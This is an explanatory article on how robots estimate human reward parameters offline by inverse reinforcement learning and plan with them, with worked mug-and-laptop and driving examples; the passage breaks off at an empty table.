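# Estimating human reward parameters offline and planning with them online in robots, and the risks of treating preferences as fixed

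## How a robot comes to act on a human's reward function

Robots that drive among people, hand them objects or fetch things for them need some account of what those people want. In robotics this is usually a reward function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Engineers cannot observe this function directly, so they infer it from the person's behaviour, which they assume is roughly optimal for it. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

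A common approach, estimate-then-control, has two stages. Engineers first fit the reward function's adjustable numbers, called its parameters, to recorded data about human behaviour. The robot then plans as if the fitted numbers were correct and permanent. This approach is still in use. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) fit reward models to stored good-or-bad ratings of robot movements, and only then train control policies to maximise the modelled reward. People stay out of the training loop, and engineers can check a finished policy before anyone meets the robot. But while the robot works, it doesn't learn anything the data missed about a person or anything that has changed since.

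### Predicting a person and serving a person

A robot can need a person's reward function either to predict what that person will do or to determine what the robot itself should pursue. A self-driving car has to predict the actions of the driver in the next lane, and that driver's reward function helps because it implies how he or she will react to a merge. The car does not try to satisfy that driver, but it should pursue what its own passenger values. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) makes this distinction with the same example, and adds that a robot meant to help a person should treat its own objective as something it has to learn from that person.

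Errors in the estimated reward function have different effects when a robot uses it to predict a person and when it uses it to act on that person's behalf. A car with a wrong estimate of another driver makes a wrong forecast, and may brake for no reason or try to merge into a gap that never opens. A household robot with a wrong estimate of its user carries out the wrong task well, and the mistake doesn't show up when its performance is measured against that estimate.

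A robot can also predict human actions without a reward function, using a neural network trained to map situations directly to actions. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car in the middle of three lanes had trucks ahead of it in the centre and right lanes, and did best by merging left in front of a simulated human driver, who would make room. The learner that assumed a reward function needed the least data, while the network trained on previously recorded interactions failed to improve even with a lot of data. The reward-based learner also performed surprisingly well when the experimenters made its assumptions about the driver false. Swamy and colleagues attribute this partly to luck, because its wrong predictions happened to combine well with a short planning horizon. The driver was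 simulated in every test, and in the first round it matched the learner's assumptions exactly, so the result is better evidence about data efficiency than about real drivers.

The case for using a reward function in service is that it carries over to new situations. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) describe a robot arm that learns from being pushed. They point out that a person who pulls the arm closer to one table also gives it information about how to move near the next table. A robot that stored only the corrected path would not learn this.

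### A mug, a laptop and two routes

Losey and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot arm that brings a coffee mug down from a cabinet while a person sits nearby. In a variant of that scene, a home robot is carrying a full mug across a room. It can take a short route over a laptop or a wide one around it. It may also be unsure whether the person wants the mug on the desk or on the side table.

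The state is everything about the situation that matters for what happens next, such as the positions of the arm, the mug and the laptop. An action is what the robot or the person does at one moment, such as a command to the motors or a push on the arm. Features are measurable aspects of behaviour that the reward function weighs. The two features in this example are the length of the route and whether it crosses the laptop. For driving, Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* lists features including distances to the road edge, lane boundaries and other cars.

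The reward parameters, written θ, are the weights on those features, and the fitted value is written θ̂. Suppose the short route is 2 metres long and the wide one 3 metres, and that the person puts a penalty of θ₁ on each metre and θ₂ on crossing the laptop. Then

reward of the short route = −2θ₁ − θ₂

reward of the wide route = −3θ₁

and the wide route is better exactly when θ₂ is larger than θ₁. Everything the robot needs to know about this person, for this choice, is which of two numbers is bigger. If the robot is unsure about the destination as well, θ can include that too, as an unknown goal beside the unknown weights.

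People choose the features of the reward function, and an algorithm estimates their weights from data. According to *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021), designers of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) driver models fix the features beforehand and use the same ones for all drivers and situations, so only the weights vary from one driver to another. If nobody included a laptop as a feature, for example, a robot would not learn to go round it, however much data it had.

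Planning means searching for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward. A robot that is uncertain about θ can plan with a belief, a probability distribution over the values θ might have, in place of a single number. Dragan writes the update of a belief b after the person does something as

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(human action | situation, θ)

where the last factor comes from a noisily rational model, in which people are exponentially more likely to pick options with higher reward. Say the robot starts out giving even odds to a careful owner (θ₂ above θ₁) and a hurried one. The owner nudges the arm away from the laptop, and the model makes that nudge four times likelier from a careful owner. The belief moves from 50–50 to 80–20.

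### Two players, two reward functions

Dragan sets all this out as a game between a human H and a robot R. The state x has three components, for the world, the robot and the human. The robot takes actions u_R and the human takes actions u_H, and each has a reward function:

r_R(x, u_R, u_H; θ_R) for the robot

r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H) for the human

Both reward functions depend on both players' actions, because each player's actions affect the other's outcome. Neither player necessarily knows the other's θ. R_R and R_H are the robot's and the human's total rewards over the T steps of an interaction.

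Taken at face value, the formulation asks both sides to solve the game, and Dragan gives three reasons not to model people that way. The computation is intractable. When the two rewards differ there are many equilibria, and nothing indicates which one the person is playing. And people do not decide everyday matters like this in any case. A cheaper approximation supposes that the person takes the robot's plan as given and responds as well as possible to it:

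u_H(u_R; θ_H) = the human actions that maximise R_H, given u_R

The robot then picks the plan with the best outcome for itself, given that response. Swamy and colleagues use the same approximation but call it a very strong assumption, because it implies that the person can read the robot's mind.

When the robot predicts someone's actions, it uses θ_H to forecast u_H, and its own parameters, θ_R, are a different set of numbers that its designers chose. When it serves someone, θ_R should equal θ_H, so the robot's own objective has unknown parameters. Real cases combine prediction and service. The robot with the mug serves its owner, but it also has to predict whether the owner is about to reach across the table.

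### Replanning without learning

Robots that work near people usually plan online, while they move. The standard technique is model predictive control, in which the robot plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes what happened, and plans again. Replanning several times a second lets the robot adapt to disturbances. If someone knocks the arm off course, the robot computes a new path from wherever the arm has ended up. But the new path maximises the same reward as the old one, so a robot with too low a value for θ₂ will head back over the laptop after being pushed away from it.

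So a robot can plan online without learning θ online. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave their car a human reward function learned through IRL. According to Dragan's account of the same project, this learning took place offline, while the car planned online by taking one action, observing the change and replanning.

An experiment that Dragan describes comes close to separating the benefit of replanning from the benefit of inferring what a person wants. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 234 people solved route-planning puzzles together with an on-screen robot. In one condition, the robot kept to its original joint plan whatever the person did. In a second, it recomputed the plan after each target the person reached, without inferring the person's intent, and teams finished significantly faster. In a third, it also inferred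 which target the person was heading for and replanned before the person got there, which beat replanning alone. The robot inferred only the next target in a puzzle whose overall objective everyone shared, which is much easier than learning a set of reward weights.

Robot designers have four main ways of arranging estimation and planning:

- With a fixed offline estimate, engineers fit θ̂ before the robot starts work and the robot plans with that value throughout, however often it replans.
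- With an estimate updated during the task, the robot revises θ̂ or its belief in response to what the person does, but chooses each action as if there were nothing further to learn.
- With active probing, designers add a bonus to the robot's objective for actions likely to reveal θ, so that a car edges towards a lane to see whether the driver there brakes.
- With joint estimation and control, a single calculation counts both the reward of an action and the use the robot could later make of what the action reveals.

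In the mug example, a robot with a fixed estimate θ̂ takes the route that scores highest under it. A robot that updates its estimate may start over the laptop, then move around it after the person pushes the robot. A probing robot might drift slowly towards the laptop to provoke a reaction. A robot that solves the joint problem would hesitate only if what it could learn were worth the delay, which depends on how unsure it is and how bad a spill would be.

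These arrangements can use most of the same components. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) built the first three on one driving model. They started with parameters learned offline, then added online estimation, and then probing, which they found significantly better than passive estimation. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, Hu and Fisac (2022) use model predictive control for the fourth. Their planner updates its belief about the human driver along each possible future, so the plan accounts for what the robot would have learned by then.

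In principle, the joint calculation is the right one. It treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of sequential decisions in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. Losey and colleagues note that an assistance game, in which the person also acts strategically, is more general. But exact solutions are intractable for robots with continuous movements, which is largely why the other three arrangements exist.

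### Three senses of "fixed"

The complaint that a robot treats preferences as fixed can mean three things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The robot may treat preferences as the same for everyone. Kim and colleagues describe the alignment of deployed robots to their users as "either highly limited or largely uniform across users". They explain that each user supplies few ratings, which are noisy, and that regulators may require every separate policy to be validated. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Personalisation* that robots that adapt to their surroundings without modelling any individual often assume an "average" user. People differ, though, even about small things. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) collected answers about a robot working near a stove. Seven people wanted the robot's hand further away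 the hotter the stove was, another wanted it at least half the countertop's width away whenever the stove was on, and another described a circle around the stove outside which the hand could go anywhere. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-PeRM* that current general-purpose robot policies struggle to follow individual preferences without further training, though fine-tuning made the preferences learnable.

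A robot may also treat preferences as constant over time. Losey and colleagues remark that people's objectives can change from task to task and even from day to day, yet their model holds θ constant while the arm moves. That is reasonable for the half-minute it takes to deliver a mug, but much less so for a profile that a household robot keeps for a year. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes instead that preferences can drift at any time, and gives the example of a changed favourite drink. However, behaviour can also change while preferences stay the same. Someone who wants more distance from a hot stove than from a cold one may have the same θ in both cases, provided that the features include the heat.

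Finally, the robot may treat preferences as unaffected by anything it does. This assumption is easy to miss because the two-player formulation does let the robot's actions u_R influence the human's actions u_H, although it leaves the reward parameters θ_H unchanged. When the car that Sadigh and colleagues built merges in front of a driver to slow them down, the driver brakes but still wants what they wanted before. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption by using the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which a system's actions can change the reward parameters themselves. An owner who has watched the robot carry full mugs over the laptop for months without a spill may stop minding. A robot that tracks drift would correctly register the lower θ₂, but its estimate would not show that the robot's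 choice of route had caused the change.

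## Fitting reward parameters from recorded behaviour

Engineers estimate θ offline in five steps. They choose features, record people doing the task or comparing robot movements, write a formula for the probability of that record under each possible θ, search for the θ that makes the record most probable, and give the result to the planner. Most of the assumptions enter in the first three steps, and none of them is visible in the final estimate.

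The driver model in Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) has five features, which cover the car's position on the road, its speed and heading, and its closeness to another car. Sadigh set the shape of each feature by hand, and the fit adjusts only the five weights. The closeness feature, for example, is a bell-shaped function stretched lengthwise, so a car ten metres ahead counts for more than a car ten metres to the side. The data came from one driver, who drove among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes and so never reacted to the driver.

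### The likelihood

The formula in the third step is a likelihood. Under the noisily rational model it is

P(u_H | x, θ) = exp(R_H(x, u_H; θ)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, ũ; θ)) dũ

As before, u_H is the person's sequence of actions and R_H is its total reward. Here, x also includes what the robot was doing. The integral is over every sequence ũ the person could have carried out, and it makes the probabilities add up to one.

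Economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at this rule separately. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) sets out both derivations. In the economists' version, people always take the best option, but each option's value includes a random private shock hidden from the observer. In the machine-learning version, people maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their choices. With the same noise scale, the two versions give identical probabilities, so nobody can tell from recorded behaviour which is true. The difference might still matter to a robot's designers. If the owner of the home robot reaches across the laptop once, the first version implies that the owner had a reason the engineers missed, and the second implies that the choice was partly random. Both versions assume that the person already knows how to do the task, which isn't true of someone still learning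 it.

Engineers can then fit θ in two ways. Maximum likelihood picks the single θ̂ that makes the whole record most probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the fitted weights make the model's average features equal the person's. For example, if the person drives on average 30 centimetres left of the lane's centre, the fitted model will too. Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over θ, updates it using the record, and keeps the whole updated distribution.

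### Eight wide routes in ten

In the mug example, the wide route beats the short one by θ₂ − θ₁, the penalty for crossing the laptop minus the penalty for one extra metre. Call that difference θ. Suppose an engineer watches the owner carry a mug across the room ten times, and the owner goes round the laptop on eight of them. With only two routes, the integral shrinks to a sum of two terms. If the noise scale is 1,

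P(wide | θ) = exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1)

The log likelihood of the record is 8 ln P + 2 ln(1 − P). It is highest at P = 0.8, which gives

θ̂ = ln(8/2) ≈ 1.39

The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of that peak. Here it is 1/√(10 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.79, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 2.94. Over that range, the owner's rate of taking the wide route goes from slightly less than half the time to 19 times in 20. Zero lies inside the interval, so the owner may not care which route the robot takes. An owner with no preference would split ten trips at least this unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 11% of the time.

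If the engineer passes the planner only the estimate of 1.39, the planner cannot take any of this into account. Eighty wide routes in 100 would also give 1.39, but with a standard error of 0.25 and an interval from 0.90 to 1.88. A robot given only the estimate behaves the same way in both cases.

If all ten recorded routes were wide, maximum likelihood would give no finite estimate, because the best fit would be P = 1, which needs an infinite θ. Engineers avoid this by capping the size of the weights or using a prior. For the 8-in-10 record, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lowers the most probable value of θ from 1.39 to about 0.90.

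Ten times as much data cut the standard error by a factor of about three. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a comparable rate for whole trajectories with linear rewards, where the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. It also shows that, when the model is correct and actions have predictable effects, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations, which is a lot of work when a person has to perform each one.

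### Why continuous motion is harder

A hand or a car can follow infinitely many paths. Even if a car's steering and acceleration each had only ten settings, there would be ten billion possible control sequences over five time steps. Because the integral depends on θ, the sum over these sequences has to be recomputed for every value of θ the search tries. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, point out that earlier methods had to work out a complete policy for each candidate reward, and that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

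Their way round this is the Laplace approximation. Near the path the person took, they replace the total reward with a quadratic that has the same height, slope and curvature. The exponential of a quadratic that curves downwards is a bell curve, and the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. The log likelihood becomes

log P(u_H | x, θ) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where g is the slope of the total reward with respect to the person's actions, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and d is the number of action values in the path. The first term is zero if the path sits exactly on a peak of the reward and negative if it sits on a slope. The second term grows as the peak gets steeper. The best θ is therefore one under which the demonstrated path lies close to the top of a steep peak.

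A case with one number shows how the terms balance. Suppose the owner likes to carry the mug 30 centimetres from the laptop, and the reward for passing at distance u is −½θ(u − 30)². Then g = −θ(u − 30) and H = −θ, and the formula gives

log P = −½θ(u − 30)² + ½ log θ − ½ log 2π

A larger θ makes the first term worse and the second better. Over many trips, the two balance at θ̂, which is one divided by the average squared deviation from 30. An owner who is typically off by 2 centimetres gets a weight of 0.25, and one who is off by 10 gets 0.01. The weight therefore depends only on how consistent the person is, and the model uses consistency to measure how much the person cares.

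With this approximation, demonstrators need only do well locally, so a driver who takes every turn perfectly on an indirect route still provides good data. However, the calculation compares each path only with small variations of itself. In the mug example, the choice between going over the laptop and going round it would therefore no longer count as evidence, although it was the only evidence in the 8-in-10 record. The formula also fails when a demonstrated path lies in a valley of the reward under the starting weights. Levine and Koltun handle this by adding a dummy feature that turns every valley into a peak, then gradually reducing its weight to zero.

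*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) instead keeps the original likelihood but estimates its integral from paths drawn at random from the current model. These samples can include distant routes if the sampler finds them.

### When different rewards fit the same record

More demonstrations narrow the interval, but some ambiguities remain however many there are.

Recorded behaviour can't separate the scale of the reward from the level of noise. With an explicit noise setting β, the likelihood is proportional to exp(β × reward), so it depends only on the product of β and θ. An owner with θ = 1.39 and β = 1 behaves exactly like one with half that θ and twice that β. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. Kang sets the noise scale to 1, as the worked example did. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations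 and Preferences*, limit the length of the weight vector to at most 1 and set β separately. The choice of convention is harmless if the robot only ranks routes by this one reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every trajectory's total by the same constant, so their order stays the same. The choice matters when designers add a penalty in other units. If the longer route carries a battery penalty of 1, an owner's preference of 1.39 outweighs it, but a preference of 0.69 doesn't.

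The demonstrations also leave parameters ambiguous when they never vary the trade-off between them. The ten trips give an estimate of θ₂ − θ₁, but not of either penalty alone. One owner might have θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2.39, and another might have θ₁ = 0.1 and θ₂ = 1.49. They behave identically in this room. In a room where the detour adds three metres, the first owner would prefer the robot to cross the laptop and the second would prefer it to go round. A few dozen trips across the second room would therefore help distinguish the owners much more than a thousand more across the first, which wouldn't separate them at all. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an error bound that weights each direction in parameter space by how sharply the likelihood curves in that direction. When θ₁ and θ₂ rise by the same amount, the likelihood stays flat, so the bound puts no limit on the error in that direction.

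If the reward is not restricted to a short list of features, many more reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any fixed pattern of behaviour, one can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour. Some of these alternatives make no practical difference. Potential shaping, for example, adds a bonus for entering a state and subtracts it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel along a route except at its ends, and the best behaviour is the same in every environment. Other alternatives explain the behaviour only because of how actions work in the environment where it was recorded, and a robot that used them elsewhere could act wrongly. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement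 Learning* (2022), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also show that observing optimal behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can, under certain conditions, determine the reward up to an added constant.

A missing feature is harder to notice because the fit still converges. Suppose the owner goes round the laptop whenever the mug is full and straight across whenever it's empty, and eight of the ten mugs were full. A model without a feature for fullness gives θ̂ = 1.39 and treats the two short routes as noise. If the proportion of full mugs stays the same, the interval narrows around 1.39 as more trips are recorded, although the owner has no such preference. The guarantees from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still hold here, but they apply to the best-fitting θ within the model, which may not describe the person.

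Finally, the recorded behaviour may not cover some situations the robot will later face. Palan and colleagues ran into this problem with a Fetch robot, a mobile base with a single arm. Fifteen people taught the arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. After training by ordinary IRL on five demonstrations, the robot in many cases didn't try to reach the goal. In several of these cases, the fitted reward put too much weight on avoiding collisions. That hadn't mattered during training, but in one of the test set-ups the block was closer to the robot, and the penalty for going near it exceeded the reward for reaching the goal.

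### Driving style and the wish to be driven

Even with complete features and plentiful data, a fitted reward describes what people do, which may differ from what they want a robot to do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested whether the two match. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator, with 14 tasks such as merging onto an expressway and stopping at lights. They later returned as passengers and rode through six of the tasks in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one.

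Participants did not know that one of the driving styles was their own. In pilot runs some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator's steering and brakes, so the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed out the sideways wobble, changed the scenery and shuffled the order. They scored each style for defensiveness using measurements such as following distance, braking distance and turning speed.

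Participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own (p = .0121), though they thought they were choosing their own. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to how they drive, and the correlation between preferred and perceived style was .86. But 46 to 67% misidentified their own style, and the correlation between perceived and actual style was only .40. One participant complained that a replay of their own driving "gave a lot of room, more than I would have".

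The p-value overstates the strength of the main result because the test treated about sixty ratings from 15 people as separate data points. The preference for defensive driving was significant on only two of the four combined test tasks. On one of the others, people chose a style more aggressive than their own, so designers can't simply fit a driver's weights and then make the car a little gentler. Some participants also judged the cars on features that the researchers hadn't measured. The simulator didn't move, so passengers may have misjudged speed, and the most popular style was only the best of four.

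Even so, the study distinguishes between predicting how these 15 people drive and choosing how a car should drive them as passengers. IRL on the first session would be reasonable for prediction, but it would estimate the wrong θ for the car. More driving data would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

Palan and colleagues cite the driving-style result as one reason not to rely on demonstrations alone. Another is that people are bad at operating robot arms. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds the limits of human cognition to the list. Comparisons avoid some of this, because the person watches two robot movements, ξ₁ and ξ₂, and picks the better one. The likelihood of an answer is

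P(picks ξ₁ | θ) = exp(βθ·Φ(ξ₁)) / [exp(βθ·Φ(ξ₁)) + exp(βθ·Φ(ξ₂))]

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals for a movement. There are only two options, so there's no integral to approximate. The drawback is that one answer carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration reflects a choice at every moment.

DemPref, the method that Palan and colleagues introduced, uses both. It first turns the demonstrations into a rough belief,

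b⁰(θ) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β_D θ·ΣΦ(demonstrations))

and then sharpens that belief with questions. β_D is a separate noise level for demonstrations. This formula leaves out the normalising integral, even though the integral depends on θ, which keeps the step cheap and makes the result suitable only as a starting point. In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten questions did as well as 20 to 35 questions without one. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the simulated arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting from three was worse than starting from one, because poor demonstrations concentrated the belief further from the truth.

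The 2019 version favoured questions whose answers the robot found hardest to predict. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that showing the same movement twice is an optimal question under this rule, because the person is equally likely to pick either one. They replaced the rule with information gain, which is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own. A choice between merging at 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour scores badly because the person can't tell the difference. The robot stops asking when the burden of answering even the best remaining question would outweigh the information gained.

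Bıyık and colleagues also proved that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The proof assumes that demonstrations follow the noisily rational model, with a θ that reflects what the person actually wants. That assumption fails for the drivers in the simulator, so their answers would first have to correct part of the prior learned from their demonstrations.

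In the Fetch study, participants compared DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions, against IRL with five demonstrations. They significantly preferred DemPref, both for how well the robot did the task and as a way to train a robot (p = .0201 for each). They didn't find it significantly easier to use, and several disliked waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

Later work has varied the form of the feedback. Bıyık's thesis adds rankings and scaled comparisons, in which people also indicate how strongly they prefer one option. Kim and colleagues (2026) used stored ratings, so people do not have to wait while a robot generates its next question. DemPref produces a belief over reward parameters, which could in principle be passed whole to the planner. In the Fetch study, however, Palan and colleagues kept to estimate-then-control, training each robot's controller in simulation on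 the learned reward function and then running it on the arm.

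## Planning against a fixed estimate

How much an error in θ̂ matters depends on how the planner uses the estimate. The self-driving car that Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016 relies on θ̂ more heavily than most, using it to predict both where another driver will go and how the car's own movements could change that. Autonomous cars more often treat other drivers as moving obstacles and plan to stay out of their way. Dragan notes that this can leave a car unable to merge onto a highway or stuck at a four-way stop.

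### Replacing the game with a prediction

The full two-player game is intractable, so the 2016 system fixes θ̂ offline, plans only a short way ahead, and assumes that the driver reacts to the car without trying to influence it.

The assumption about the driver has two steps. At each moment, the driver guesses the rest of the car's plan from what it has done so far, and chooses the best reply to that guess. Sadigh then sets the guess equal to the car's real plan, reasoning that people can extrapolate accurately over such a short period. The driver's best reply under θ̂, written u_H*(u_R), therefore depends on whatever plan the car is considering, and the car looks for the plan that works out best for itself once the driver has replied:

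u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

This is a nested problem, because the car has to solve the driver's problem for every plan it tries, and again each time it replans.

The result depends heavily on what the driver is assumed to know. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) includes an alternative model in which the driver expects the car to hold its current speed, so the driver's planned response is the same whether or not the car is about to merge. In the 2016 model, the driver in effect sees the merge coming and starts to make room. Sadigh accepts that this would not work with an adversarial driver, but argues that it is good enough for everyday traffic.

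The planner also drops the noise used to fit the driver model and assumes that the driver always picks the best action sequence. Sadigh lists planning with a range of possible responses as future work.

### How the car calculates its influence

To improve a plan, the car needs to know how its reward would change if it altered the plan slightly. There are two contributions:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

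The first term is the direct effect of the car's movement. The second is the indirect effect through the driver. Its last factor, ∂u_H*/∂u_R, is how much the driver's response changes when the car's plan changes. This factor is hard to compute because the response is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no explicit formula.

Sadigh finds it by implicit differentiation. At the driver's best reply, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. If the car changes its plan a little, the driver moves to a new best reply, where the slope is zero again. The two changes in slope must therefore cancel:

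(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0

and so

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the fitted reward function, so the car's estimate of how its actions affect the driver depends entirely on θ̂. The derivation also assumes a smooth reward and a driver who is free to respond, which excludes one who is already braking as hard as possible. The search is local. It improves a starting plan step by step and can miss a better plan that looks very different.

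A small example shows what the second term does. Suppose the car cuts u metres into the gap in front of a driver, who restores b metres of it by braking. The driver dislikes braking, with weight θ_b, and dislikes being short of space, with weight θ_s:

R_H = −½θ_b·b² − ½θ_s(u − b)²

The second derivative with respect to b is −(θ_b + θ_s) and the cross derivative is θ_s, so the driver restores θ_s/(θ_b + θ_s) of each metre the car takes. If θ̂ has θ_b = 1 and θ_s = 3, this fraction is three-quarters.

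Say the car earns a point for every metre it takes and loses half the square of the remaining shortage:

R_R = u − ½(u − b)²

A car that treats the driver as an obstacle assumes b = 0 and takes 1 metre. A car that predicts the braking but leaves out the second term of the gradient stops at u = 4, where the shortage reaches 1 metre. If it includes that term, it calculates that each further metre adds only 25 centimetres to the shortage, so it takes 16 metres.

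*Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reports a similar effect in simulated overtaking. The car's short-range planner omitted this term, which made the computation easier and the car less aggressive.

### Merging, blocking and backing up

Sadigh tested the planner in three driving scenarios. The car's basic reward was similar to the one fitted to the human driver, with weights on features such as speed and avoiding collisions. In each scenario, Sadigh added a term that rewarded the car when the human driver responded in a particular way.

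- On a highway, with the driver in the next lane, the added term penalised the square of the driver's speed. The car merged in front so that the driver would brake.
- With the car ahead of the driver in the same lane, the added term rewarded it for getting the driver to move left, or in another version right. The car blocked two lanes, leaving the third one open.
- At a four-way stop, the added term rewarded the car if the driver crossed first. The car backed up slightly, which made it safer for the driver to go.

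Nobody programmed these manoeuvres individually, and the model does not represent one car signalling to another. In the model, the driver goes first at the junction because the reversing car is further away, although a real driver might also take the movement as an invitation to go first.

Sadigh and colleagues also found that the car merged ahead of the driver without an added reward term, simply to reach its own goal faster. According to their poster, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind in the same situation.

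Ten people then drove against the car in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Eight were men and two were women, and all were licensed drivers with at least two years' experience. Sadigh compared how they drove when the car had only its basic reward with how they drove when it also had the added term.

In the highway scenario, drivers' squared speed was significantly lower when the car planned to slow them down (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < .0001). In the lane scenario, drivers moved left or right depending on which direction the car was rewarded for, and the effect on their position was significant (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < .0001). At the four-way stop, significantly more drivers crossed first when the car was rewarded for it (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < .0001). Sadigh also plotted a simulated driver who exactly followed the estimated reward parameters, θ̂. In the highway scenario, the real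 drivers slowed down as predicted, but their responses did not match the simulated driver's.

The large test statistics come mostly from repeated runs by the same ten people, so they are better evidence about these drivers than about drivers in general. The two conditions differed in the car's reward function, so the study shows that a car rewarded for slowing people down does slow them down. But almost any driver will brake for a car that pulls in front, whatever their weights, so the results support θ̂'s prediction of the direction of the response much more strongly than its prediction of the size. In the cut-in example, the size made the difference between taking 1 metre and taking 16.

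Other results are more direct evidence on whether it helps to model how the driver will respond. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that a car planning with the offline estimate was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle. When Swamy and colleagues made their simulated driver match the planner's assumptions, a planner of this type merged in front of the driver fastest and earned the highest reward, while one of the alternatives usually waited for the driver to pass.

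### The engineering case for a fixed estimate

The nested problem is already demanding because the car has to predict how a driver will respond to every plan it considers. With θ̂ fixed, it does this for one driver model instead of a range of them, and Sadigh's planner runs in close to real time.

The same estimate can also be used in more than one planner, so engineers do not have to collect new data each time they change the planner. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* used a reward learned from a single driver in two different models of how people respond. The car switched between these two models and a third while driving, to balance accuracy against computing time.

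With a fixed estimate, the car also gains nothing by edging towards a driver to test their reaction, because no reaction will change θ̂. It may still cut in front of that driver if it predicts that doing so will save time.

Perhaps the strongest argument is that engineers can examine a fixed reward function before any car uses it. If the car revised its estimate on the road, they would have to test every estimate it might reach. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* sets out a procedure for checking driver models against recordings of real traffic, preferably of drivers who don't know they are being recorded. Engineers first check whether the model predicts the right manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and then whether it gets details such as gaps and timing right. The order matters because a predicted path can be slightly to one side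 of the real one and still run into the car in the next lane, an error that a check based only on the average distance between the paths would miss.

When the researchers applied the procedure to a driver model replicated from the 2016 system, it predicted the correct manoeuvre only 40% of the time. They had refitted the model to highway recordings and simplified one feature, so the result does not measure the accuracy of the original θ̂. They also did not measure how much the errors would harm any particular car's driving. However, they found that none of the studies proposing such planners with IRL-based driver models had validated those models on natural driving. The designers could have tested the reward function but tested the car in simulation instead. Ten people in a top-down simulator are a poor substitute for real traffic because they face no danger and feel no motion.

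Sadigh developed another pre-deployment test, which searches for driver behaviour that would make the planner fail. It assumes that a driver's true total reward differs from the fitted one by at most δ. The driver might then choose any action sequence whose fitted reward is within 2δ of the predicted best, because that sequence's true reward could be up to δ higher than its fitted reward, and the predicted sequence's up to δ lower. The test searches these sequences for the one that is worst for the car.

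In simulation, the car's lane change stayed free of collisions until δ reached 0.11, but its intersection crossing failed at 0.025. To find out how large δ might be in practice, Sadigh asked a person 100 questions about which of two trajectories was better, and estimated a bound of 0.1 from the answers. At that bound, the lane change would pass and the crossing would fail. Sadigh notes that people may not drive the way they say they prefer, but the test can still identify a dangerous manoeuvre before the car tries it around people.

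### When the driver does not yield

Suppose the driver in the cut-in example has θ_b = 3 and θ_s = 1 instead of the values in θ̂, and so restores only a quarter of each metre the car takes. The table gives the car's reward for each way of planning.

| How the car plans | Metres taken | Reward if the driver matches θ̂ | Reward if the driver restores only a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
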